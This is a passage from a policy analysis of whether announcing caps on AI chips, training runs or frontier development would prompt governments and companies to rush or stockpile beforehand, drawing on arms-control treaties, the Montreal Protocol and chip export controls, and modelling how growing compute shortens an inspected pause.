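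Davidson doubts the last of these conditions most. A country that caught its rival cheating would have to give up its own data centres to destroy the rival's. It would also have to accept the loss of chip factories and robots, because otherwise the cheater could rebuild quickly. By then these would make up most of the economy. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would here discourage the destruction on which the plan depends, so the cheater might keep its chips.

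A few days of hesitation could also be too long if the intelligence explosion takes only days, and the cheater might copy its best models elsewhere before losing the data centres. Davidson suggests that the two governments might eventually let reliable AI systems order the destruction of data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a monitoring error could then destroy most of the economy.

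He leans towards the opposite order, banning new data centres and chip factories first and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments that change their minds can add chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that companies depend on. He is not sure this is safer overall, because improved algorithms could leak to secret projects.

Davidson's alternative amounts to a freeze on chips, so each country's baseline would matter more than under Plan A. Plan A gives latecomers more room to grow, with China's share rising from 8% to 20% by 2040. This might help persuade China to sign without building up first, though Davidson objects that it would also leave China much stronger if the deal failed.

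### Destroying chips or limiting their use

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed destroying a large part of the existing chips, along with the chip factories and their machines. The reader expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, which would make a collapse of the deal much less dangerous. Buyers who expected their chips to be destroyed would normally cancel orders, but the proposal includes compensation. If governments paid the full price of each destroyed chip, early buyers would lose little, so the effect on orders would depend heavily on the terms of compensation.

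According to one reply, a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be a far greater advantage in a world with few chips left than under Plan A. A government that expected its rival to destroy most of its chips would therefore have more reason to hide some of its own beforehand.

Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Their list of interim measures includes a limit on how companies divide their computing power, for example 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development. A limit like this has no baseline date, and the amount of research it allows grows with the company. A company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for research, and one with 200,000 could use 40,000. A company could expand its research at any time, but for each chip it added to research, it would have to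 buy five and find customers for the other four.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, and Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" ask for the ability to slow AI development. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Neither text sets a baseline, so a company that wanted to prepare for a limit would have to guess what governments would count.

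### Grandfathering in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already gives providers of older AI models more time to comply than providers of new ones. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the European market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

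The Act sets no caps. Providers have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also, among other duties, carry out safety testing and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can revise the Act's computation thresholds without a full vote of the European Parliament.

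Releasing a model on 1 August 2025 instead of a day later could give a company two more years to comply. Only about one of those years spared it enforceable duties, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Companies also replace their leading models quickly, and a 2027 deadline does little for a model that nobody uses by then.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, although releasing it a week earlier would have secured the extra time. This is consistent with the exemption being worth little, but one release cannot show how other developers behaved. Companies would have far more reason to avoid a ban on large training runs than a duty to write documentation, so the Act is a weak guide to how they would respond to such a ban.

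The Act also differs from the training limits in that a developer qualifies by putting a model on the market, not by training it. A company hurrying to meet such a deadline would have to release the model publicly. Regulators can easily date a release, but the deadline might tempt the company to cut short its safety testing. A cut-off based on the start or end of training would avoid that temptation, but regulators would need access to the company's internal records to confirm the date.

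### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next meeting is due by November and that the White House also announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each country would tell the other.

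None of these terms limits chips or training, so the two governments have not set a baseline that companies could raise in advance or a starting date they could rush to beat. The channel could still make later limits easier to negotiate. Each government might learn something from incident reports about how the other uses its largest systems, but not how many chips the other has.

The SALT talks produced a freeze two and a half years after their first formal session. The AI dialogue started without an agreed limit to negotiate, and Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in the AI race.

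## What made the rush large or small

People rushed most when they could store something that would still be useful after the limit began, and when factories or laboratories were ready to supply more of it. The length of the warning mattered less. American weapons laboratories carried out 37 tests in the last seven weeks before the 1958 moratorium, while American power plants had four years' notice of the sulphur cap and, as a group, bought no extra coal.

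The table includes two limits from the Montreal Protocol. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, were used as refrigerants and spray-can propellants. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced many of them and do less damage.

| Limit | Set by | Notice | What could be stored | Baseline | Room to speed up | Measured buildup | Did it take hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defences (Safeguard), 1972 | Agreement | 2½ years of talks | Sites, until traded away | Equal ceiling | Depended on Congress | 1 of 12 planned sites finished | Yes |
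| Missile freeze, 1972 | Agreement | A year or more | Launchers | In service or under construction | Considerable | No clear rush | Yes, for launchers |
| Nuclear test halt, 1958 | Parallel promises | 10 weeks | Test results | None | Many tests already planned | 37 American and 19 Soviet tests | For 34 months |
| 150-kiloton test limit, 1976 | Agreement | 21 months | Test results | Equal ceiling | Slow, because of deep drilling | 12 very large American tests, after 1 in the previous 20 months | Yes |
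| CFC freeze, 1989 | Agreement | 4 years from the promise of talks | Gas | 1986 | Unknown | 200,000 tonnes, by a doubtful estimate | Yes |
| HCFC freeze in developing countries, 2013 | Agreement | 5 years | Gas | Average of 2009–10 | Idle plants in China by 2013 | Not measured | Yes |
| Sulphur cap, 1995 | American law | 4 years | Coal, but burning it required allowances | Fuel use in 1985–87 | Little | None across all plants | Yes |
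| Huawei controls, 2019–20 | American rules | Months of rumours | Chips and parts | None | TSMC raised output | About 52 billion yuan of extra inventory | Yes, after a delay |
| H20 controls, 2025 | American rule | Months of rumours | Chips | None | Under a third of orders filled | Perhaps 130,000 extra chips | Yes |
| Rented computing power, 2026 | American rule | 3 or 4 days | Reservations, which the rule could void | None | Existing data centres only | Unknown | Too early to tell |

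### Supply and lasting usefulness

More notice did not reliably produce a bigger rush, because something other than time was usually the limit. Nvidia could not make enough H20s in early 2025, and the laboratories preparing for the 150-kiloton limit needed deep holes before they could fire their largest devices. Ten weeks was enough for a rush of tests in 1958 because the laboratories had already proposed many of them. What suppliers can deliver in the time available is probably a better starting point for predicting the size of a rush than what buyers order.

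Most of the measured stockpiles were large compared with normal trade. Huawei's inventories at the end of 2019 were about 45% higher than its sales growth would explain. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter before the restrictions were about 50% above the previous year's quarterly average, and European imports of HFCs nearly doubled in the year before quotas began. The estimated CFC stockpile was only about 6% of output over five years. These percentages measure different things, so only the large gap between CFCs and the rest is informative.

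Buyers stockpiled things that would keep their value, such as chips that would run for years in their own data centres. The sulphur cap gave plants no such reason to stockpile high-sulphur coal, but those plants also had long contracts and little spare capacity, either of which could have prevented a rush on its own. The 2026 rule doesn't isolate the effect of a limit on use either, because it also gave almost no notice. No case in the table combines a limit on use with long notice and plenty of spare supply, so the table can't show how well a limit on use works by itself.

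### Limits that a rival has to accept

A government that rushes before a treaty risks its partner refusing to sign, asking for better terms or starting its own rush. The target of an export control has no deal to lose, so it gains little from restraint unless an obvious rush would make the control come sooner. This might explain why the clearest stockpiles belong to companies facing American controls, and why the Soviet Union let some of its new silos go dormant while negotiating a freeze.

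The nuclear tests don't fit this explanation well. Both superpowers hurried to test in 1958, and the halt began anyway. Each may have valued its own last tests enough to tolerate the other's. India refused to sign the comprehensive ban in 1996, but it objected to the advantage other countries had gained over decades of testing.

The agreements and the export controls are also hard to compare. Huawei and Nvidia publish accounts and Soviet planners did not, so a stockpile of chips is easier to detect than extra missiles built ahead of a freeze. Most of the agreements covered weapons or tests, while the export controls covered goods that a company can order by the thousand. The CFC freeze comes closest to separating the effect of a treaty from the effect of the type of goods, because governments agreed to it and factories mass-produced the goods. Its estimated rush was small, which supports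 the idea that a treaty discourages rushing. But private companies made the CFCs, and a company that raised its output to gain a larger quota would have left its government with the diplomatic risk.

Bargaining chips should be measured by how much of them remains after the deal, because their owner plans to show them off and give them up, while a stockpiler plans to keep what it buys. For Safeguard, one site remained, and for the cruise missile, a whole class of weapons did.

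A rule that stops stockpiling may not stop states from building weapons as bargaining chips. Suppose two states negotiating a freeze agree that each may keep only weapons built before last January. A state that wants a bigger stockpile has no reason to build more, because it would have to scrap them. But until the agreement is signed, a state that wants a bargaining chip can still build new weapons and demand a concession for scrapping them.

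Almost every limit in the table took hold, but this is weak evidence that rushes do little harm, because the table mostly lists limits that governments adopted. An agreement that a rush prevented would not appear there. The proposed ban on multiple warheads in 1970 may be an example, because each American test made it less attractive to Moscow.

### A baseline in the past

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, agreed in September 1987 and printed by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 1990, dealt with padding by basing its limits on 1986, a year that had already ended. From July 1989, developed countries had to keep annual CFC consumption at or below the 1986 level. Production could exceed its 1986 level by up to 10%, but only to supply developing countries or to let members move production between them. The consumption limit then fell to 80% of the 1986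 level in 1993 and 50% in 1998.

One clause allowed some countries to add output from unfinished factories to their 1986 figure. To qualify, a factory had to meet all of these conditions:

- The country had begun building it, or signed a contract for it, before 16 September 1987, the day of the signing.
- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- The country finished it by the end of 1990.
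- The extra output did not raise national consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

The 1972 missile freeze counted every silo under active construction when it was signed. Under the Montreal rule, a company that ordered a factory in spring 1987 to beat the treaty would have failed the second condition, even if construction had begun by September.

Governments began to expect a treaty before the baseline year, 1986, had ended, though they signed it afterward. In March 1985, 43 countries agreed to negotiate binding limits in 1987. A producer who guessed that the treaty would use a recent year as its baseline could have raised output in 1986.

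Industry figures don't show clearly whether producers padded their 1986 baselines. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, which collects confidential reports from the main manufacturers, shows that combined output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most important types, grew by 1% in 1985, 6% in 1986 and 8% in 1987. The 1986 jump is consistent with padding, but output grew even faster in 1987, when it could no longer raise the baseline. Producers may not have known which year would count, or may have been stockpiling. Ordinary demand could also explain the growth in both years.

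### The estimate of 200,000 tonnes

Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund tried to measure the effect in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (2003). They had separate production figures only for the United States, so they treated the other producers, mostly in Europe and Japan, as a single rival. They estimated how strongly each side's output responded to the other's, allowing for economic growth and the price of oil.

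| Period | Extra American output per extra tonne made elsewhere | Extra output elsewhere per extra American tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–74, before scientists identified the danger | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–82, before binding limits were in prospect | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–87, leading up to the treaty | 0.58 | 1.78 |

American producers became less aggressive while producers elsewhere became more so. Auffhammer and colleagues calculate that this change added about 200,000 tonnes to world CFC output in the last period compared with the first, or 1% of all the CFCs made since their invention. They suggest that American companies were ahead in developing substitutes and so had less need to defend their CFC business. Many European governments were also less keen on the treaty.

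The estimate probably overstates the treaty's effect. Outside the United States, the response rose by 0.72 between the first and last periods, but 0.63 of that came before 1983. The paper attributes the earlier change mainly to the American ban on non-essential aerosols in 1978, which left a market for others to take. The remaining increase of 0.09 is smaller than the margin of error on either of the later figures. A separate test found that behaviour changed in 1983, but the world economy was also recovering from a recession at about that time. With only 30 years of data and two players, the study can't reliably separate these causes.

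Whatever its size, the rush did not stop the limit from working. By 1990 output of the two gases was 38% below the 1986 level. The United Nations Environment Programme's data table *US Production of Group I CFCs* shows that American production was 3% above the 1986 level in 1989 and 36% below it in 1990. Du Pont, a large American producer, also contributed to the decline by announcing in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

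### A baseline in the future

In September 2007, UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* set developing countries' baseline for HCFCs at the average of 2009 and 2010, with a freeze in 2013. Producers therefore had over two years to prepare before the first baseline year ended. For developed countries, UNEP's *Annex C* gives a baseline from 1989, three years before governments first added HCFCs to the treaty.

The 2007 decision was still an improvement. EPA's *Montreal Adjustment*, an American government summary, records that the previous schedule would have frozen developing countries' HCFCs at their 2015 level. Demand was growing because these gases were replacing CFCs, and UNEP put the increase in developing countries at 20% a year. If consumption had kept growing at that rate, a 2015 baseline would have been about 2.7 times the 2009–10 average, which would itself have been more than 50% above the 2007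 level. Such growth would raise a baseline far more than the estimated CFC rush did, even if no one tried to inflate it.

Nobody seems to have estimated how much extra HCFC producers made in 2009 and 2010 because those years counted. Atmospheric measurements show that worldwide HCFC emissions did not rise appreciably between 2007 and 2012, which is some evidence against a large rush. But gas can stay in storage or inside an air conditioner for years before it leaks, and developed countries were cutting their own use at the time, so an increase elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

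Any increase in output would also have had several possible causes. The campaign group EIA (2007) complained that the Clean Development Mechanism, which awarded carbon credits for emission cuts in developing countries, gave companies a perverse incentive to make more HCFC-22. A factory could earn credits by destroying a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22.

China did have more HCFC factories than it needed. In 2013 the treaty's fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030, and China agreed to retire idle capacity as well, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China’s Production of HCFCs* (2013). Producers may have built the extra factories to raise the baseline, or because they expected more demand. If they expected to be paid for idle factories, they would also have had a reason to build them that was unrelated to the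 counting years.

The limit had an effect here too. Refindustry's *HCFC consumption and production in developing countries* reports that developing countries' production of HCFC-22, the most widely used HCFC, began to fall in 2014.

Governments again used a future baseline for HFCs, and China Chemical Reporter noted that some Chinese producers hurried to build before it. EIA's *China’s emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* puts China's 2023 consumption at 85% of the cap that began in 2024. Possible reasons for the gap include a padded baseline and weaker demand after the baseline years.

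### Using a past date

A past baseline date works well against padding if it falls before people start to expect a limit. The 1986 date was probably a little late. Negotiators could make padding less effective by averaging several years. A company that produces 30% more than usual for one year raises a one-year baseline by 30%, but a three-year average by only 10%.

Setting the baseline in the past does not stop stockpiling. The Montreal Protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so CFCs stored before the freeze did not count against later limits. A company could not have increased its country's quota by making more CFCs in 1988, but it could have made extra to sell later.

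Setting quotas from a past date also penalizes countries that have already held back. The American aerosol ban cut the country's CFC use years before the treaty, which probably gave it a smaller quota. If countries learn that restraint lowers their quota, fewer will act before the next treaty. Past dates also penalize fast-growing countries, which is one reason developing countries might refuse to sign. The Protocol made refusal less attractive by requiring members to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of its start.

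Old records may be incomplete, and the 1987 text accepted the "best possible estimates" where a country had no data for 1986. That gave governments some room to inflate their baselines on paper. In 2007 the parties asked their fund to help developing countries survey their HCFC use because they lacked reliable figures. A future baseline gives officials time to collect better data, but it also gives producers time to raise production before it is measured. An old baseline may also no longer fit the market. For HCFCs in developed countries, negotiators added 2.8% of 1989 CFC use to 1989 HCFC use, which left some room for companies that were still switching from CFCs to HCFCs.

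### Starting at once or standing still during talks

A government acting alone can put a limit into effect almost immediately. IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs* reports that the freeze on HFC factory capacity China announced in December 2021 took effect four days later, which was too soon for anyone to start a factory. But the government exempted projects that already had environmental assessments, so a company that had expected the ban could have protected its plans by getting an assessment early, without building anything.

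A rule that takes effect immediately is hard on people who started legal work in good faith, and exempting them restores part of the incentive to start early. Such a rule also gives officials less chance to find mistakes in it. If buyers learn that rules are announced without warning, they may stockpile on rumours instead.

Treaties can rarely impose limits quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, officials had to circulate a proposal to tighten the limits at least six months before the meeting that would consider it, and the change took effect six months after the parties received formal notice of the decision. Producers therefore had at least a year's warning. A treaty has to rely more on a baseline from an earlier year, or on halting the buildup during negotiations.

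In an interim standstill, each side promises not to expand while the talks continue. The side agreement before the 1972 missile freeze covered only the period between signing and entry into force, which was too late to affect the main baseline. An earlier standstill could also limit bargaining chips, since neither side could build new ones to trade away.

The main drawback of a standstill during negotiations is that it hurts the side that is behind. The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a missile freeze in the 1960s, when it was catching up, and would have found a standstill no more attractive. A country that is ahead might also accept a standstill and then negotiate slowly, because delay preserves its lead. An expiry date would limit that tactic, but would give both sides a date to prepare for.

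A standstill also has to limit the right quantity. The European Community promised in 1980 to cap its capacity to make CFCs, but world output grew by about 6% a year from 1983 to 1987. A capacity cap doesn't prevent such growth if existing factories have spare capacity. And because a standstill begins before the treaty does, each side has to use tools it already has, such as satellites or trade records, to check compliance.

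### Equal ceilings and limits on use

Under an equal ceiling, a country cannot raise its limit by rushing beforehand. The missile defence treaty allowed each country two sites regardless of what it had built, and the 150-kiloton limit was the same for everyone. The laboratories still hurried to get results they could keep.

Negotiators first have to agree what should be equal. An equal amount per country favours small states, while an equal amount per person favours populous ones. Countries above the ceiling must cut immediately and may refuse to sign, while those below it can grow. A ceiling high enough to satisfy the leader may restrain nobody, as happened with multiple warheads at Vladivostok.

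The 1987 Montreal Protocol based developing countries' baselines on their future consumption, but capped them. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and related gases per person could delay their cuts by ten years. Their baseline would be their average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country of 100 million people using 10,000 tonnes could therefore triple its baseline by 1997, but going above 30,000 tonnes would gain it nothing. A cap like this limits how much countries can gain by inflating their baselines, without giving them all the same quota. It works only if it is low enough, since a country using 0.1 kilograms per person still has a strong reason to expand.

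Limits on use cover goods that people bought before the rule began. Governments tried a version of this with methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In March 2004 they agreed to cap new production for exempted uses in 2005 at 30% of the 1991 level, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). Countries had to meet any need above that from existing stockpiles. The following year, governments also agreed that countries must report their stocks.

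Counting stocks makes stockpiling less attractive, because each tonne in store can reduce the new production a country may request. It also gives countries a reason to hide their stocks. Regulators have to watch warehouses and users as well as factories and ports, which is much more work. The original Montreal limits avoided this work by counting only production and trade.

Owners will object to losing the use of something they bought legally. A government can compensate them, but generous compensation encourages others to stockpile before the next limit. It can instead let existing stocks run down over a fixed period, which gives early buyers a smaller reward but delays the full effect of the limit. Goods may also move to places the rule doesn't cover, as some B300s apparently did after November 2026, so a limit on use usually needs controls on resale.

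## Whether announcing a compute cap would set off a race

Governments could cap AI compute by banning the purchase of chips, freezing the number each country holds, limiting the size of training runs, or halting frontier training. Each cap would give companies and governments an incentive to rush a different activity before it took effect.

| Cap | What people would hurry to do | What they would keep |
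|---|---|---|
| Ban on buying chips | Buy chips | The chips, for as long as they run |
| Freeze on holdings at current levels | Buy chips before the count, or declare more than they own | A larger quota, and any chips that inspectors never find |
| Ceiling on training runs | Finish a larger run | The trained model |
| Halt to frontier training | Finish a run, and buy chips for the restart | The trained model, and a larger cluster when the halt ends |

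A worldwide ban on buying would reward early buyers more than an export control does. Under an export control, rivals elsewhere keep buying newer chips, so a stockpile falls further behind each year. If nobody can buy, last year's chips remain close to the best available until they wear out.

Before a freeze on holdings, a government might understate its stock both to hide chips and to gain an advantage in the talks. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that talks on AI could follow a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions.

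A laboratory that finishes a large training run before a ceiling begins gains a lead, but rivals may catch up by training more efficiently. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a laboratory finishes a run ten times larger than the coming ceiling, rivals who obey the ceiling could match its model in about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. Barnett thinks governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Those restrictions would prolong the early finisher's lead, giving laboratories more reason to hurry.

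A finished model is also very hard to take away. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models, the numbers learned in training, take up only about a terabyte, and that a state probably couldn't prove it had deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few, so if a laboratory finished a dangerous model during the notice period, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones.

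### A leader with 100 units and a follower with 20

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 20, and both stocks double every six months. The two governments announce that a freeze on holdings will begin in a year. The 5-to-1 ratio is realistic, since MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of outside estimates, gives the United States about 75% of the world's frontier compute and China 15%.

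In an ordinary year the leader would buy 300 units and the follower 60. The table shows what happens if they buy more, first with doubling every six months and then with slower growth.

| During the notice year | Stocks if compute doubles every six months | Ratio | Stocks if compute grows 2.6-fold a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rushes | 400 and 80 | 5.0 | 260 and 52 | 5.0 |
| Both buy a fifth more than usual | 460 and 92 | 5.0 | 292 and 58 | 5.0 |
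| Only the follower rushes, and buys half as much again | 400 and 110 | 3.6 | 260 and 68 | 3.8 |

The slower rate is closer to current estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reported in its *Data Insights* in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which means it doubled about every nine months. In January it had put the doubling time at seven months. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed since 2024, but says they are not statistically significant.

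At either rate, ordinary buying adds far more compute than the rush. With six-month doubling, the leader buys 300 units it would have bought anyway and 60 more because of the freeze. Shortening the notice period would therefore limit the total more than preventing the rush would. With six months' notice, the leader would reach 200 units at its usual pace, or 300 if it doubled its purchases. Both totals are below the 400 it would reach in a year at its usual pace.

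If only the follower rushes, the balance changes but the total hardly does. The follower's rush is also much easier to supply than a matching one by the leader. The follower needs 30 extra units, about 8% of the 360 that the two countries would normally buy that year, while the leader would need another 150, or 42%, to restore the 5-to-1 ratio.

China might still struggle to buy half as much again. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. A Chinese rush would therefore depend largely on how quickly Huawei and its suppliers could raise output. Money is also a limit; Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Los Angeles Times that China's leading AI companies were much more financially constrained than American ones. But the Chinese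 government could pay for the chips if it thought the freeze was likely and wanted a larger quota.

### Limits on supply and finance

Companies can stockpile only as many chips as factories make. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them (listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). If buyers are already taking every chip the factories can make, announcing a cap would raise prices and lengthen queues before it raised output.

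Suppliers would find it hard to expand within a year. Barnett writes that a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and lithography machines. Memory now makes up almost two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost, according to Epoch AI, so a memory shortage would quickly hold back chip production. Buyers also need buildings with enough electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months. That is fast for construction, but developers planned those sites long before they opened.

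A rule that based quotas on the number of chips owned would credit owners even for chips they couldn't power, so some might fill warehouses with them. If the rule counted only chips in working data centres, buying idle ones would not raise a quota, although the owner could save them for later.

Supply has grown faster in the past. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and about 2.5-fold a year since. A sudden rise in demand can therefore bring much more supply, but in 2023 the industry was far smaller and Nvidia had just introduced the H100. Epoch AI also reports that the total computing power of the Google TPU chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Because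 advanced chips take about three months to make and factory capacity is booked well ahead, Broadcom must have planned most of that increase much earlier.

An expected cap could also make investors less willing to pay for new data centres. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and would earn 130 without a cap, but only 70 with one. If investors think there is a 30% chance of a cap, they would expect the data centre to earn 112 on average. Its shareholders might still go ahead, but its lenders would face a 30% chance that it won't earn back its cost.

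The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce their spending on scaling if large investments in AI fail to pay off. A ceiling on training could cause such a cut by delaying the better models that investors were counting on. A freeze on holdings could instead raise the income of data centres already running, because scarce computing power would command higher rents. Lenders might therefore refuse to finance a site due to open after the freeze and compete to finance one due to open before it.

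The wider market would probably react as well. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. A fall in share prices would make raising money harder for many companies at once. It would also pressure governments to weaken or abandon the cap, and buyers who expected this would have less reason to rush. The sale of thousands of B300s after the November 2026 rule shows that a limit on use can leave companies with chips they no longer want.

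### Rushing with existing chips

Shortages make it much harder to buy new chips than to use existing ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power in May equalled about 20 million H100s, and that frontier laboratories were using only a minority of it. A laboratory rushing to train a larger model before a ceiling on training runs took effect could rent some of the rest, even if the world's supply of chips did not grow.

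A laboratory could also divert chips from serving customers to training. If it normally gives half its computing power to a training run, it could give the run 90% and finish nine months of work in five, assuming the work speeds up in proportion. It would lose revenue and annoy customers, but it wouldn't have to wait for a factory to make more chips. The two caps that limit training would therefore be the easiest of the four to rush against.

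Contracts offer another way to move early. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites The Information's estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them multi-year. OpenAI also gets most of its computing power through long-term rental contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. These companies had ordinary business reasons to sign. But if a cap exempted capacity already under contract, other companies could sign similar deals just to qualify, especially if the deals were cheap to cancel. The contracts would count before anyone had paid the full cost, as silos under construction did in 1972.

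Governments may also hide chips that they or their companies already own. Barnett warns that states expecting a global prohibition might stockpile compute to keep some of it unmonitored and refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Chips already cross borders without proper records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI finds consistent with smuggling.

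The missing servers are a tiny part of the world's computing power, but they could do a lot of training that a cap would forbid. At about $30,000 per H100, $3.2 billion would buy at most 107,000 of them, or roughly 0.5% of the world total in May 2026. The draft treaty from MIRI, where Barnett works, limits a single training run to 10²⁴ operations. A single cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half speed could reach that limit in under six hours.

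### How compute shortens an agreement

Chips that a country buys openly and holds legally can also make a pause harder to sustain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan modelled a leader and a follower that both stop frontier development while their stocks of chips keep growing. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly continues development, it advances through both its own research and diffusion, or learning from the leader's work.

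Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the gap in capability, and *δ* the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. If *a* stays constant, the follower catches up with a leader that has stopped in

(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. Catching up therefore takes longer than the six-month lead suggests. Gan set the numbers so that it takes 12 months, following a proposal by the AI Futures Project.

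More chips raise *a*, which shortens that time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research runs twice as fast with four times the compute. After one year of a pause that both countries obey, a follower that began to cheat would need 8.6 months to catch up. After two years, it would need 5.7 months. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

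Gan then asks how long both countries would prefer an inspected pause to a race:

1. In the example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2.
2. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance that they miss it for *w* months is e^(−*mw*), and a cheater they catch ends up in the race.
3. Cheating does not pay if 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) is no more than 2.5. That requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.
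4. Inspections cost each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the amount it gains from pausing instead of racing, so *m* cannot exceed about 0.056.
5. Together, the last two conditions require *w* to be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months of the pause.

At that point the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving their cost would let the agreement last 31.8 months, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the countries also promised to do the same amount of safety research and inspectors could verify it, the pause would be worth more to both and could last 25.5 months.

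The 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections without data on how governments value these outcomes. The calculation also counts the follower as the winner once it passes the paused leader, although in the same simulation a leader that waited the full 36 months would still finish first. It gives the follower a fixed 12 months to detect cheating by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement could last only 12.4 months.

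Gan gets the same 12.4 months for two equal rivals when a 12-month advantage is decisive. If compute doubled every nine months, which is closer to current estimates, the formula for equal rivals would give about 17 months. Slower growth doesn't change the general conclusion, but it moves the date by several months.

The model does not include a rush before the pause, because compute grows at the same rate whatever the countries expect. It can still be used to estimate roughly what a rush would do. In the earlier example, a rush by both countries left the follower with 15% more chips. With six-month doubling, the follower would have reached that level 1.2 months later without a rush, so the agreement would last about 17.7 months instead of 18.9. If the follower rushed alone and began with 37.5% more chips, the agreement would last about 16.1 months.

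These changes are fairly small, partly because Gan's follower gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. A follower that relied on its own research would gain more from extra chips. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. In that case, the two countries could not sustain an agreement at the example's inspection costs.

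Freezing chip stocks throughout the pause would stop the catch-up time from shrinking, except through hidden chips. On these numbers, the freeze would be worthwhile even if both countries rushed to buy chips before the count. The rush would shorten the agreement by one to three months, while uncapped growth in compute would eventually end it.

### Fast progress after a pause

Since 2023, critics of a pause on AI training have warned about a hardware overhang. If chips keep improving and companies keep buying them during a pause, developers could use that hardware for larger training runs once the pause ends, causing a sudden leap in capabilities.

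An overhang would form even if the pause took everyone by surprise, whereas a rush happens beforehand and only because people expect a limit. A rush usually adds little to the overhang. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year during a five-year halt, the stock would become about 119 times larger. A rush that gave everyone 12% more chips at the start would raise that to about 133 times.

The overhang could be much smaller if companies stopped expanding. They would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use to train better models. Chips would still improve, though. If the computing power sold at a given price doubled every two and a half years, the same budget would buy four times as much after five years. The overhang could therefore be anywhere from fourfold to 119-fold, depending mainly on how profitable it was to run existing models.

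Critics of a pause worry more about how quickly AI advances than about the level it eventually reaches. With gradual progress, researchers can study one model and correct mistakes before the next arrives. After a long pause, the next model might be so much more capable that corrections developed for earlier models no longer work. Critics also expect safety research to suffer during a pause because researchers would have only older models to test.

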